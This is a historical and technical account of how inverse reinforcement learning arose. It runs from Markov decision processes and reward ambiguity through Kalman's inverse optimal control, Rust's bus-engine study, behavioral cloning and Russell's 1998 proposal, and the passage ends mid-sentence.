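# The origins of inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning, 1998 to 2010

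## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of observing how a person, animal or machine behaves and inferring the reward function it seems to be pursuing. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and the agent acts to collect a high total. Apprenticeship learning is the related problem of getting a machine to perform a task from recordings of an expert performing it, often by inferring a reward function. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed inverse reinforcement learning under that name in 1998. Over the next twelve years, researchers developed algorithms based on the idea and used them for tasks such as flying model helicopters through aerobatics and predicting taxi drivers' routes.

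The ordinary, forward problem has to come first, because nearly every inverse method solves it along the way.

### The forward problem

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to behave by trial and error, from rewards and penalties. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), two years before Russell's proposal. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. At each step the agent observes the state s, picks an action a, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects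 the future. In a driving problem, for example, the state should include the car's speed as well as its position.

The reward function defines the task, and r(s) denotes the reward in state s. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, the player loses one point for each stroke until the ball is in the hole, and this rule alone makes fewer strokes better. When rewards are mostly negative, as in route planning, authors tend to flip the sign and call them costs.

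The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret γ in three ways: as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. The choice of γ can change which behavior is best. In one of their examples, the agent chooses once among three paths, whose discounted totals at γ = 0.9 are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5. The second path is best at that value, but at γ = 0.2 the first is best because its rewards come soonest. Inferring rewards from behavior therefore requires knowing or assuming a discount factor.

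A policy, π, is a rule that fixes the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the agent collects if it starts there and follows the policy from then on:

V(s) = expected value of r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum. Everything after its first term is simply the value of the next state, discounted once, and for a policy with one action per state this gives the Bellman equation:

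V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summing over the next states s′

In words, the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states. Writing the equation for every state gives a linear system with one equation and one unknown per state.

The action value, usually called Q, is the value of taking some action a now and returning to the policy afterwards:

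Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Q provides a test of whether a policy is optimal. It is, exactly when no state offers an action with a higher Q than the one the policy picks. The values of an optimal policy satisfy a Bellman equation of their own, in which the best available action replaces the policy's action:

V(s) = r(s) + γ max Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), taking the maximum over actions a

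### A world with two states

A simple example is a world with two states, L and R, and two actions, stay and switch. Both actions always work. The agent always switches in L and stays in R. The reward is 0 in L and 1 in R, and the discount factor is 0.9.

An agent in R stays there forever and collects 1 at every step, so the Bellman equation is V(R) = 1 + 0.9 V(R), which gives V(R) = 10. An agent in L collects nothing and moves to R, so V(L) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. These values include the starting state's reward, as they do in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). If the agent instead received the reward on arriving in R, V(L) would also be 10, and the agent would behave the same way.

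The action values follow from the two state values:

| State | Q of stay | Q of switch |
|---|---|---|
| L | 8.1 | 9 |
| R | 10 | 9.1 |

In both states, the agent's action has a value 0.9 higher than the alternative, because the alternative puts the agent in L instead of R for the next step. Heading for R is therefore optimal.

A planner who knew the rewards could find an optimal policy by value iteration, which starts from a guess at the values and repeatedly applies the optimal Bellman equation. Starting from zero, the first three rounds give (0, 1), (0.9, 1.9) and (1.71, 2.71) for V(L) and V(R), which eventually converge to (9, 10). The policy is already correct after the first round, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that in larger problems too it often settles long before the values do. This affects how much computation inverse methods need, since many of them repeatedly guess a reward,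 solve the forward problem for it and compare the result with the expert's behavior.

### Turning the problem around

So far, the reward was given and the behavior was calculated from it. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the agent switch out of L and stay in R. The observer knows what both actions do but not the reward values, and has to work out which rewards would explain the behavior.

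*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) stated the general problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives a more formal version. The input is an MDP without its reward function, together with either the expert's whole policy or a set of demonstrations, which are recorded runs of states and actions. The output is the reward function that best explains the policy or demonstrations.

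In the two-state world, rewards of 0 for L and 1 for R explain the behavior, as do 0 and 5, or −3 and 2. Any pair works if the reward for R is at least as large as the reward for L. Even 0 and 0 works, because every action is then optimal. This problem is called reward ambiguity, and more data would not resolve it here because the observer already knows the entire policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make the general point that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward.

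Behavioral cloning copies an observed policy by learning a direct mapping from situations to actions. This looks simpler than inferring the reward behind the policy, but a reward can remain useful when circumstances change. Suppose someone rewires the two-state world so that "switch" now leaves the agent in place and "stay" moves it. An agent with the copied policy keeps choosing "switch" in L and never leaves, for a value of 0. An agent that has learned that R has a higher reward than L works out the new best actions and still gets 9. Abbeel and Ng describe reinforcement learning as resting on the presupposition that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That holds only for a reward that captures the task. Rewards of 0 in both states are consistent with the original behavior but don't favor any action in either world.

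### Recovering, performing and predicting

Researchers have wanted different things from the inverse problem, and a method can serve one purpose well and another badly.

Some want to recover the reward, and so find out what the agent is trying to achieve. One use Ng and Russell named for their algorithms was discovering the reward function that a natural system optimizes. By this standard, an observer of the two-state world who answers "0 and 5" has the reward right except for its scale, while one who answers "0 and 0" has learned nothing.

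Others want a machine that performs as well as the expert. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter for this goal, since a learner that plans with rewards of 0 and 5 heads for R and collects exactly what the expert collects. Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance, measured by the expert's unknown reward, and said that their algorithm might never find that reward. But a reward can explain the expert's behavior and still be inadequate for this goal. A learner that plans with rewards of 0 and 0 has no reason to leave L, and if it stays there it collects 0 where the expert would have collected 9.

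Another aim is to predict what the expert will do next. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict which roads taxi drivers would take, and regarded recovering a driver's exact reward weights as an "ill-posed problem". Suppose a commuter has two equally good ways home and always takes the one past the bakery. An apprentice can take either and do as well as the commuter, but a forecaster who cannot tell the two apart will name the wrong one about half the time. A forecaster should also predict the expert's mistakes, which an apprentice should not copy. If the agent in the two-state world dawdles in L one time in ten, a forecaster who combines rewards of 0 and 1 with perfect optimality gives dawdling a probability of zero, and a single lapse refutes the model. Prediction from rewards therefore needs some account of how people fall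 short of the best action.

How to score a method depends on the purpose as well. Arora and Doshi warn against measuring the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, since rescaled rewards produce the same behavior, while rewards that differ in only a few places can produce very different behavior. Counting the states in which the learned policy agrees with the expert's can also mislead, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They prefer to measure performance by the gap between the value of the expert's policy and that of the learned policy, both computed with the true reward. Researchers can compute this gap in simulations, where they wrote the true reward themselves, but not for a human driver, whose true reward they don't know.

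### Features and weights

A reward function can assign a separate number to each state, but highway traffic has far too many states to infer every number from a few demonstrations. Most early methods therefore assume that the reward depends on a short list of features, which are measured properties of the state.

Driving is the standard example. Abbeel and Ng observe that a driver trades off a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, keeps away from the curb and farther away from pedestrians, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could write down the reward function for driving well. The goal is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but it is hard to turn into a function of the states with a weight on each consideration.

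The usual form is linear. With features φ₁ to φₖ and reward weights w₁ to wₖ,

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), or w · φ(s) for short

In an invented example, three features equal 1 or 0 according to whether the car is in the right lane, off the road, or in collision with another car, and their weights are 0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. Cruising in the right lane then earns 0.1 per step, hitting a car there earns 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and driving on the verge earns −0.3. If only the next step matters, a driver who has no other way past a slow car will drive onto the verge. If the weight on leaving the road were −0.55, the same driver would hit the car. An observer who sees the car swerve can infer that driving on the verge has a higher reward than hitting a car in the right lane, but can't infer the exact weights. The driving simulator that Abbeel and Ng built used fifteen features of this sort,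 five for the car's lane (counting the verge on each side) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in that lane.

The linear form is flexible because a feature can be any function of the state. With one feature per state, it can represent every possible r(s). In the two-state world, for example, the reward is linear in the features "in L" and "in R", with weights 0 and 1. However, using more features means learning more weights from the same demonstrations. Linearity also simplifies the forward problem, because the value of a policy is the weighted sum of the expected discounted totals of the features, with the same weights as the reward. The 2004 algorithm works with these totals, which are called feature expectations.

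### What the early methods took for granted

Most early methods assume that the observer sees the states and actions in full and knows the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities. Without the dynamics, the observer cannot work out what the agent passed up. If an optimal agent never leaves L even though it can switch to R, the reward in L must be at least as high as in R, but if the switch is broken, staying in L is no evidence of this. For road traffic, a map provides much of the necessary information about the dynamics. Ziebart and colleagues modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions.

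The methods also need the right features in advance. A driver may avoid a street because of the glare of the evening sun. If no feature records glare, the inferred weights will attribute the avoidance to something else about the street, such as its narrow lanes. Abbeel and Ng showed that the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation of the true reward. This bound protects performance on the task at hand, but it doesn't help explain why the driver avoids the street.

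Authors differ most on how good the expert has to be. Ng and Russell assumed the observed behavior was optimal. Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert tries to maximize a reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and promised a learner that performs about as well as the expert, however good the expert is. Ziebart and colleagues expected their drivers' behavior to be noisy and imperfect, and built a probability model around that. But some assumption of competence seems unavoidable. An observer who allowed for any degree of incompetence could explain the two-state agent's behavior equally well by supposing that the reward is 1 in L and 0 in R and that the agent always chooses the wrong action.

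## Before 1998: Inferring objectives in control theory, economics and robotics

Control engineers and economists were inferring objectives from behavior well before Russell named the problem. Roboticists were also teaching machines by demonstration, but mostly without trying to infer the demonstrator's objectives.

### Kalman's inverse problem

Control theory studies how to steer a physical system, such as an aircraft, by adjusting its inputs. The state x is usually a list of continuous quantities like position and speed, and a control law (the engineers' term for a policy) computes the input u from x. By the early 1960s engineers had a standard solution for systems with linear dynamics, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and a quadratic cost:

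total cost = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The matrix Q penalizes deviations of the state from zero, and R penalizes control effort. The best control law is then linear, u = −Kx, and the engineer finds K by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation.

Engineers often chose the weights Q and R by trying different values until the resulting controller looked good. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman, who had developed much of this theory, posed the reverse problem: given a control law, find every cost that it minimizes. He solved it for constant linear systems with one input, quadratic costs and a fully measurable state. A stable law is optimal for some such cost exactly when a quantity called the return difference has magnitude at least one at every frequency, which roughly means that the feedback never amplifies a disturbance.

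A one-variable system shows that the condition rules out some stable controllers. Suppose dx/dt = x + u, so that x moves away from zero without control. The law u = −Kx stabilizes the system whenever K is greater than 1. If the cost per unit of time is qx² + u², the Riccati equation gives q = K² − 2K. A controller with K = 3 is therefore optimal for q = 3. With K = 1.5, q is −0.75, which would reward moving away from zero. That controller is stable but isn't optimal for any sensible cost of this form, and it fails Kalman's test, which here requires K to be at least 2.

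Whether a controller counts as optimal depends on the form of the cost, however. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system with this kind of memoryless feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include products of state and control. The controller with K = 1.5, for example, minimizes the total of (u + x)² + 0.25x². Calling a controller optimal is therefore informative only if the set of possible costs is restricted. Even within Kalman's class, different costs can produce the same controller, as 3x² + u² and 30x² + 10u² do.

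Obermayer and Muckler (1965) ran into these difficulties in an early attempt to apply the idea to people. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, they asked what criterion a human operator optimizes when using a control to keep a displayed error small. They took published linear models of human tracking and solved the Riccati equation backwards for the criterion's weights. There were too few equations to determine every weight, so they set the weight on control to 1 and allowed only squared terms for the state. The recovered weights showed little consistency, and several were negative, which would imply that the operator wanted larger errors.

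Obermayer and Muckler did not conclude that the operators were irrational, since a person who minimizes absolute error might appear suboptimal when judged only by squared error. The fitted models might also have omitted quantities the operators were responding to, and in one case adding a moderate response to a missing variable made the weights positive. Obermayer and Muckler had also left the operators' reaction delay out of the models, and most conditions had only one subject. The results therefore provide little evidence about human objectives either way, but they illustrate how errors in the assumed model can distort the inferred cost function.

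Kalman's own solution covered a single input. For several inputs, later researchers had a frequency test that worked if they already knew R. The general case became tractable with linear matrix inequalities, which Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, describe as constraints requiring a weighted combination of symmetric matrices, plus a constant matrix, to be positive semidefinite (the matrix counterpart of "not negative"). Such problems are convex, and computers can solve them efficiently. In a book the following year, the same group treated the inverse problem with both Q and R unknown. Once K is given, the conditions for optimality are

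BᵀP = RK and (A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) + KᵀRK + Q = 0

where xᵀPx is the cost still to come from state x. The unknowns P, Q and R appear only linearly, so a solver can search for all three together, with Q positive semidefinite, R positive definite and a technical condition to exclude degenerate costs. It either finds a cost that explains the controller or establishes that none exists.

This answer was complete, but it applied only to systems with linear dynamics and an exactly known control law. Someone observing a driver has only some recordings, which contain mistakes. The answer also gave no reason to choose one cost function over another when both fit.

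### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists worked with imperfect records from the start. In structural estimation, they fit the parameters of a decision maker's objective to data, instead of fitting a rule that describes the decisions directly, because the objective might stay the same when prices or policies change.

Thomas Sargent's *Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules under Rational Expectations* (1978) was an early example. Sargent assumed that firms maximize expected discounted profit and that changing the size of the workforce quickly is expensive. The solution to the firm's problem restricts how employment and wages can move together over time. He estimated the model by maximum likelihood from aggregate US data. As in Kalman's problem, the objective was quadratic, so the best decision rule was linear and Sargent could write it down explicitly.

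Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, and replacing it too late risks breakdowns, which annoy passengers. Zurcher supplied maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust used 104 of these buses, which gave 8,156 monthly observations of mileage and decisions, to estimate the costs behind Zurcher's choices. He described this task as the "inverse" of the usual replacement problem, in which the analyst starts from known costs.

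Zurcher replaced engines at anything from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, whereas a fixed mileage threshold would be the best policy if only mileage mattered. Rust explained the variation by assuming that Zurcher knew things that the records omit. For example, a driver might have reported that a bus was running badly, or every service bay might have been full. Rust regarded the easier solution, adding random error to the threshold rule, as inconsistent because it supposes an optimizing agent who then departs from the optimum at random. His model represents the omitted information as two unobserved terms, ε(keep) and ε(replace), which shift the costs of the two actions from month to month. Zurcher sees these terms before choosing, but the statistician knows only their probability distribution.

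With mileage x since the last replacement, the immediate payoffs are

- keep: −c(x) + ε(keep)
- replace: −RC − c(0) + ε(replace)

where c(x) is the monthly operating cost at that mileage, including Zurcher's estimate of lost goodwill, and RC is the cost of a replacement. Let v(x, i) be the long-run value of action i without this month's ε: the known part of the payoff plus the discounted expected value of continuing optimally. Zurcher replaces the engine when v(x, replace) + ε(replace) is the larger total. If the unobserved terms are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability of this has a simple form, known as the logit formula:

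P(replace | x) = exp v(x, replace) / [exp v(x, keep) + exp v(x, replace)]

If keeping and replacing have equal value, the probability of replacement is one half. If keeping is better by 3 units, the probability falls to about 5 percent. The distribution of the ε terms also simplifies the Bellman equation. Before the next month's ε terms are known, the value of being at mileage y is, up to a constant, log[exp v(y, keep) + exp v(y, replace)], which is a smoothed version of the maximum of the two values.

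Estimation then means finding the costs under which the recorded decisions were most probable. For each bus, the likelihood is a product over months:

L(θ) = Π P(iₜ | xₜ, θ) × p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, iₜ₋₁, θ)

Here iₜ is the decision in month t, p gives the probabilities of monthly mileage, and θ stands for the unknown parameters. A bus that kept its engine for 60 months and then got a new one contributes 60 probabilities of keeping and one of replacing. The full likelihood is the product of the likelihoods of all the buses.

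No formula gives v, so Rust used two nested loops. The inner loop solves the Bellman equation for a trial θ, and the outer loop adjusts θ to raise the likelihood. With mileage divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles, one evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives took about four minutes on an IBM PC. Many later inverse methods have the same structure.

Engines for the company's newer buses cost about 25 percent more to replace than those of its 1975 buses, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust's model explained this by estimating that Zurcher believed monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, against $1.70 on the older ones. Rust also rejected the hypothesis that Zurcher considered only the current month's costs. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found discrepancies in how the data had been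 processed, but correcting them left the p-values of these tests essentially unchanged.

Rust acknowledged the limits of what could be inferred from the decisions. Adding a constant to the payoffs of both actions changes no choice, so only differences in operating cost are identifiable. The choices alone don't fix the scale either, so Rust used the known price of an engine to obtain dollar figures. A higher replacement cost and a lower discount factor both delay replacement, which made their effects hard to separate. Several shapes for c(x) fitted about equally well, so Rust showed Zurcher the replacement rates they implied and asked which looked most like his own practice. This is a sensible way to choose, but it relies on evidence from outside the observed behavior.

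The most doubtful assumption is that, given mileage, the unobserved terms in one month are unrelated to those in the next. A fault that Zurcher worked around for half a year would violate it. Rust tested the assumption and found strong evidence of a violation for the newer buses, but not for the 1975 buses.

Rust could use the recovered costs to predict what Zurcher would do at engine prices he had never faced, by solving the replacement problem again at the new price. A regression of replacements on price would have had almost no price variation to draw on, because prices had barely moved during the study.

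Rust's study of Zurcher's decisions came closer to inverse reinforcement learning than any other work before 1998. Rust inferred an objective from imperfectly predictable choices in a sequential decision problem, and his logit formula reappears in the maximum-entropy methods of 2008 to 2010. But he wrote a cost function by hand for one kind of decision, to explain and forecast investment. He wasn't asking how a machine could infer the objectives of agents in general, or learn to do Zurcher's job.

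### One objective for many arm movements

In biomechanics, researchers used objectives to explain the regularity of movement. When a person reaches for something, the hand's speed typically rises and falls in a smooth bell shape. Neville Hogan proposed in 1984 that limb movements minimize jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, squared and added up over the movement. For a movement of length D that lasts a time T and starts and ends at rest, the position at time t is then

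x(t) = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), with s = t/T

The speed peaks halfway through the movement, at 1.875 times the average. A single principle predicts the whole course of the movement from its length and duration.

In 1989, Uno, Kawato and Suzuki suggested that the arm instead minimizes changes in the torques at its joints. The minimum-jerk model predicts a straight hand path between any two points. The torque model accounts for the arm's mass and geometry and predicts curved paths for some reaches, which Uno and colleagues also observed in people. For many ordinary reaches, though, the two models predict similar paths, so observing those reaches can't show which objective is right.

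Abbeel and Ng later cited both models as evidence that simple reward functions can explain complicated behavior, and noted that researchers had usually built such functions by hand. A scientist guessed an objective, derived the movement it implied and compared that movement with recordings. Work on animal gaits and foraging, which Russell would draw on in 1998, used much the same method. None of this work provided a procedure for inferring the objective from the recordings.

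### Copying the expert's actions

Most roboticists who taught machines by demonstration used behavioral cloning, which does not infer the expert's objective. It uses the expert's recorded decisions as labeled examples for any supervised learning method.

Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, first described in 1989, was a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University using coarse images of the road. Pomerleau trained the first version on simulated road images, and by 1991 a network could learn from about five minutes of a person's driving. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Claude Sammut and colleagues recorded three people flying a fixed flight plan in a simulator, 30 times each. They divided the flight into seven stages and trained separate decision trees for the elevators, ailerons, throttle and flaps in each stage. The autopilot could take off, follow the plan and land.

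These were considerable successes for a method that needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a planner. The method's weakness is that the learner's own actions determine which situations it faces next. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from the edge. If the network steers slightly wrong, the car drifts to a position that is rare in the training data. The network is likely to make a larger error there, and the errors keep growing until the car leaves the road.

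Suppose, for illustration, that a cloned policy errs 1 percent of the time in familiar states and a task lasts 100 steps. If it recovered from each error immediately, it would make an average of one wrong move per run. If the first error left it lost for the rest of the run, it would spend an average of about 37 steps astray. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that, in the worst case, the gap between a cloned policy's performance and the expert's grows with the square of the task's length. Testing the policy on held-out recordings of the expert would not reveal the problem, because those recordings also come from familiar states.

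Pomerleau dealt with this problem by shifting and rotating the camera images to make the car appear off course, then labeling each altered image with the steering that would bring it back. This worked because the right correction is easy to calculate for a car on an open road. In effect, the designer supplied, for this one task, the knowledge of what the driver wants that was missing from the recordings. A learner that had inferred the objective and had a model of how the car moves could have calculated the correction itself.

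### A reward taken from one demonstration

Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot Learning from Demonstration*, gave their robot a reward function taken from a human demonstration. The robot, a humanlike arm, had to swing a hanging pendulum upright after watching a person do it. Repeating the person's motions was not adequate, so the robot learned a model of the task from repeated attempts, and a planner used the model to find actions that scored well on the reward. Planning with the model made learning fast, while a separate component that corrected the robot's commands without using the model helped to compensate for errors the model could not represent.

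The reward penalized the squared departure from the demonstrated trajectory. In simplified form, with x(t) for the state at time t and x*(t) for the demonstrated state, it was

r(t) = −(x(t) − x*(t))²

Unlike a cloned policy, this reward gives the robot an incentive to return to the path when something pushes it off. But Atkeson and Schaal chose the form of the penalty in advance and took only the path from the demonstration. The reward does not show which parts of the person's motion mattered for getting the pendulum upright.

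Copying a demonstrated path is acceptable when following the path is the task. Abbeel and Ng observed that it would not work for highway driving, because the traffic is different every time. A driver who repeated yesterday's lane changes at the same moments today would soon collide with another car. A reward for driving has to depend on things that matter in any traffic, such as the distance to the car ahead.

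## 1998: Stuart Russell proposes inverse reinforcement learning

Russell introduced the term "inverse reinforcement learning" in July 1998, in a talk at the Annual Conference on Computational Learning Theory. The published version, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), is three pages long, and about half of it covers another subject.

That subject is how to build an agent that learns to act when it cannot observe the full state of the world. For example, a driver cannot see the cars behind a truck and has to remember them. In the abstract of his 1997 talk *Uncertain Learning Agents*, Russell suggested that AI had only recently begun to take this difficulty seriously. His 1998 proposal combined two existing tools. A probabilistic model of how the world changes converts the agent's sensor readings into a probability for every possible state, and reinforcement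 learning then finds the actions that work best given those probabilities. Some problems still had to be solved before anyone could test the complete agent.

In the other half, Russell asked whether reinforcement learning is also a good model of how animals and people learn. To test such a model, a scientist has to know what reward the animal is learning from, and nobody can observe that directly. Nine of the 23 works Russell cites belong to this half, six on animal learning and movement and three from economics and decision analysis.

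### What a bee wants

Biologists had already applied reinforcement learning to bee foraging, among other cases, and Russell cites one such study. In an earlier version of that study, *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski modeled an experiment with bumblebees and artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microliters of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microliters and the rest were empty. Both colors yielded the same amount on average, but the bees made 85 percent of their visits to blue flowers.

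The model bee keeps a predicted reward for each color and corrects it after each visit by a fraction of the error. It multiplies both predictions by a number μ, which controls how strongly it favors the higher one, and then chooses between the colors with the logit formula that Rust used for engine replacements. The model bees made 83 percent of their visits to blue. When the experimenters swapped the two types of flower, visits to blue fell to 23 percent for the real bees and 20 percent for the model bees.

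To run the model, Montague and colleagues had to decide how much reward a bee gets from a given amount of nectar. They assumed, citing biomechanical grounds, that the reward rises with volume but gradually levels off. Such a curve favors the steady blue flower. If the reward were the square root of the volume, for example, a blue flower would be worth 1.41 and a yellow one 0.82 on average. If the reward were the volume itself, both would be worth 2.

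The close match with the real bees is only weak evidence for the curve. Suppose that the reward is just the volume in microliters, that μ is 1, and that the bee remembers only its last visit to each color. After an empty yellow flower, the bee predicts 0 from yellow and 2 from blue, so it picks yellow only 12 percent of the time, and it keeps that prediction until it tries yellow again. After a full yellow flower, it picks yellow 98 percent of the time, but the next one is probably empty. In the long run, this bee also makes 83 percent of its visits to blue. Either a taste for steady rewards or a short memory can therefore produce the same preference, and the version of the model that best matched the real bees had a short memory.

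Russell objected that such work treated the reward function as fixed and known, when it is a hypothesis that could be wrong. Two years later, Ng and Russell expanded on the bee example in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A bee might weigh nectar against flight distance, time, and the risk from wind and predators, and it is hard to see how a biologist could know the weights in advance.

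### Why horses gallop

Russell cited the idea that horses change gait to save energy as an example of a reward hypothesis that had turned out to be wrong. It had seemed a natural conclusion from a 1981 study in which Donald Hoyt and Richard Taylor measured how much oxygen horses used when walking, trotting and galloping at various speeds. Each gait was the most economical over its own range of speeds, and horses that chose their own speed tended to choose economical ones.

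Ten years later, Claire Farley and Taylor found that horses switched from a trot to a gallop at a speed where galloping took more energy than trotting. But the switch reduced the peak forces on their muscles and bones. When the horses carried weights, they switched at a lower speed but at about the same level of force. This suggested that force triggers the change, perhaps because a horse that keeps trotting risks injury.

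The energy hypothesis had looked right because, in unloaded horses, speed, energy use and force all rise together. The added weights changed the relation between speed and force, so the two explanations predicted different behavior. Even so, horses may care about both energy and force. Russell listed several attributes that could matter in running, including speed, efficiency, stability, and wear on muscles, tendons and bones. The scientific question is then how an animal weighs them against one another.

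### The problem statement

Russell defined the inverse problem as determining the reward function that an agent is optimizing. The observer has measurements of the agent's behavior over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment, which includes the agent's own body.

Each of these inputs prevents a particular mistake. A bee that flies past a full flower without seeing it has not rejected it, so the observer may need to know what the bee sensed. The observer needs a model of the horse's body to calculate the forces that trotting would have produced at a speed where the horse galloped. Farley and Taylor's weights illustrate why the variety of circumstances matters.

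The definition assumes that the agent is optimizing something, which is surprising coming from Russell. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he recalled working in the late 1980s and early 1990s on the theory of agents with limited computing power, because calculating the best action isn't feasible even in chess. In 1998 he allowed that an animal's behavior might not optimize any reward, but he offered no model of how a limited agent falls short of the optimum.

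### The debt to utility theory

Russell took the idea of a reward with several weighted attributes from multiattribute utility theory, for which he cited Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). This theory helps people choose between options that differ in several ways, such as jobs with different salaries and commutes. In its simplest form, the utility of an option with attributes x₁ to xₙ is

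u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Each uᵢ is a rating of one attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight kᵢ measures how much that attribute counts. The linear reward functions of inverse reinforcement learning have the same structure, with features in place of attributes.

Adding up attributes in this way requires that they don't interact. Suppose a coin toss gives someone either a high salary with a short commute or a low salary with a long one. A second coin toss gives either a high salary with a long commute or a low salary with a short one. Both tosses offer the same chance of a high salary and the same chance of a short commute, so they are equally good according to the formula. If a person prefers the second because it rules out the worst combination, representing that preference requires a utility function that includes products of the attributes.

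A decision analyst finds the weights by interviewing the client, for example by asking how much salary they would give up for a commute that is half an hour shorter. An observer can't interview a bee, but can infer similar trade-offs from its choices. Suppose a bee is indifferent between a patch with 3 microliters of nectar, 10 seconds away, and another with 5 microliters, 30 seconds away. Two extra microliters then make up for 20 extra seconds, so a microliter is worth 10 seconds of flight. If the farther patch is also more exposed to predators, this observation no longer determines how much flight time a microliter is worth, because the extra nectar compensates for both the time and the danger. The observer needs a second comparison, such as between a sheltered and an exposed patch at the same distance.

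The bee example simplifies the problem by treating each choice in isolation, as did the applications of utility theory that Russell had in mind. In a sequential problem, the patch a bee chooses now determines which patches are nearby afterwards. The observer therefore has to compare long-run values instead of immediate rewards, and computing those values requires solving the forward problem.

Russell acknowledged that economists, including Sargent and Rust, had already extended the inference of preferences to sequential decisions. He thought that many of their basic results would carry over but that they had done very little on algorithms, experiments or control. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied the problem in any generality in computer science, control theory, psychology or biology. That claim needs some qualification for control theory, where Kalman had posed the same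 question in 1964 and engineers had solved it completely for linear systems with quadratic costs by 1994. Russell's 23 references include none of that work. His problem was more general than Kalman's, but some of the difficulties he went on to list were familiar to control engineers.

### The questions Russell left open

Russell posed research questions but offered no algorithm or experiment. He first asked what an efficient algorithm would look like, how hard the problem is in general, and whether some kinds of reward function allow a direct formula. He also asked when a reward function consistent with the observed behavior exists, and to what extent the behavior determines a unique one.

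Russell also asked how noise affects the inferred reward, how to measure the fit between a reward and the behavior, and how much observation it takes to get within a given distance of the true reward. Another question was how to design experiments that reveal as much as possible about the reward. An experimenter who can add weights to a horse or refill flowers can learn more about it than someone who can only watch.

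Russell considered agents that do not behave optimally. He asked whether a reward function might explain an inconsistent agent's behavior within particular regions of the state space, and whether an observer could infer an agent's reward while it is still learning. In the flower experiment, the bees needed one to three visits to change their preference after the swap. An observer who treated those visits as optimal choices would conclude that the bees liked the unpredictable flowers.

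Russell sketched one possible approach, which was to choose the reward weights by maximum likelihood, as econometricians did. An algorithm would start from a guess and repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that makes the observed behavior more probable. Calculating that direction is difficult because a change in the weights can change the optimal policy. Russell suggested differentiating through the algorithm that computes the policy.

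This only works if behavior varies smoothly with the reward. In the two-state world, a perfectly optimal agent switches out of L with probability 1 if it strictly prefers R and probability 0 if it strictly prefers L, however large the difference in reward. The likelihood is therefore flat on both sides of a jump, so an algorithm can't use its slope to find a better estimate of the reward. Rust avoided this problem with his unobserved terms, which made the probability of each choice vary smoothly with the costs.

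### The designer's problem

Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998 mainly for scientific reasons, but he also suggested that solving it could be a good way to learn from experts. For tasks such as walking, diving and driving, a designer may have only an intuitive idea of the reward function that would produce the desired behavior.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treated this practical motive as equal to the scientific one. Ng and Russell observed that ordinary reinforcement learning may be unusable when the designer has only a very rough idea of the right reward, as with "driving well." They proposed recovering the reward from an expert and then using it to generate behavior. They wrote that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does (quoted in Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement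 Learning*).

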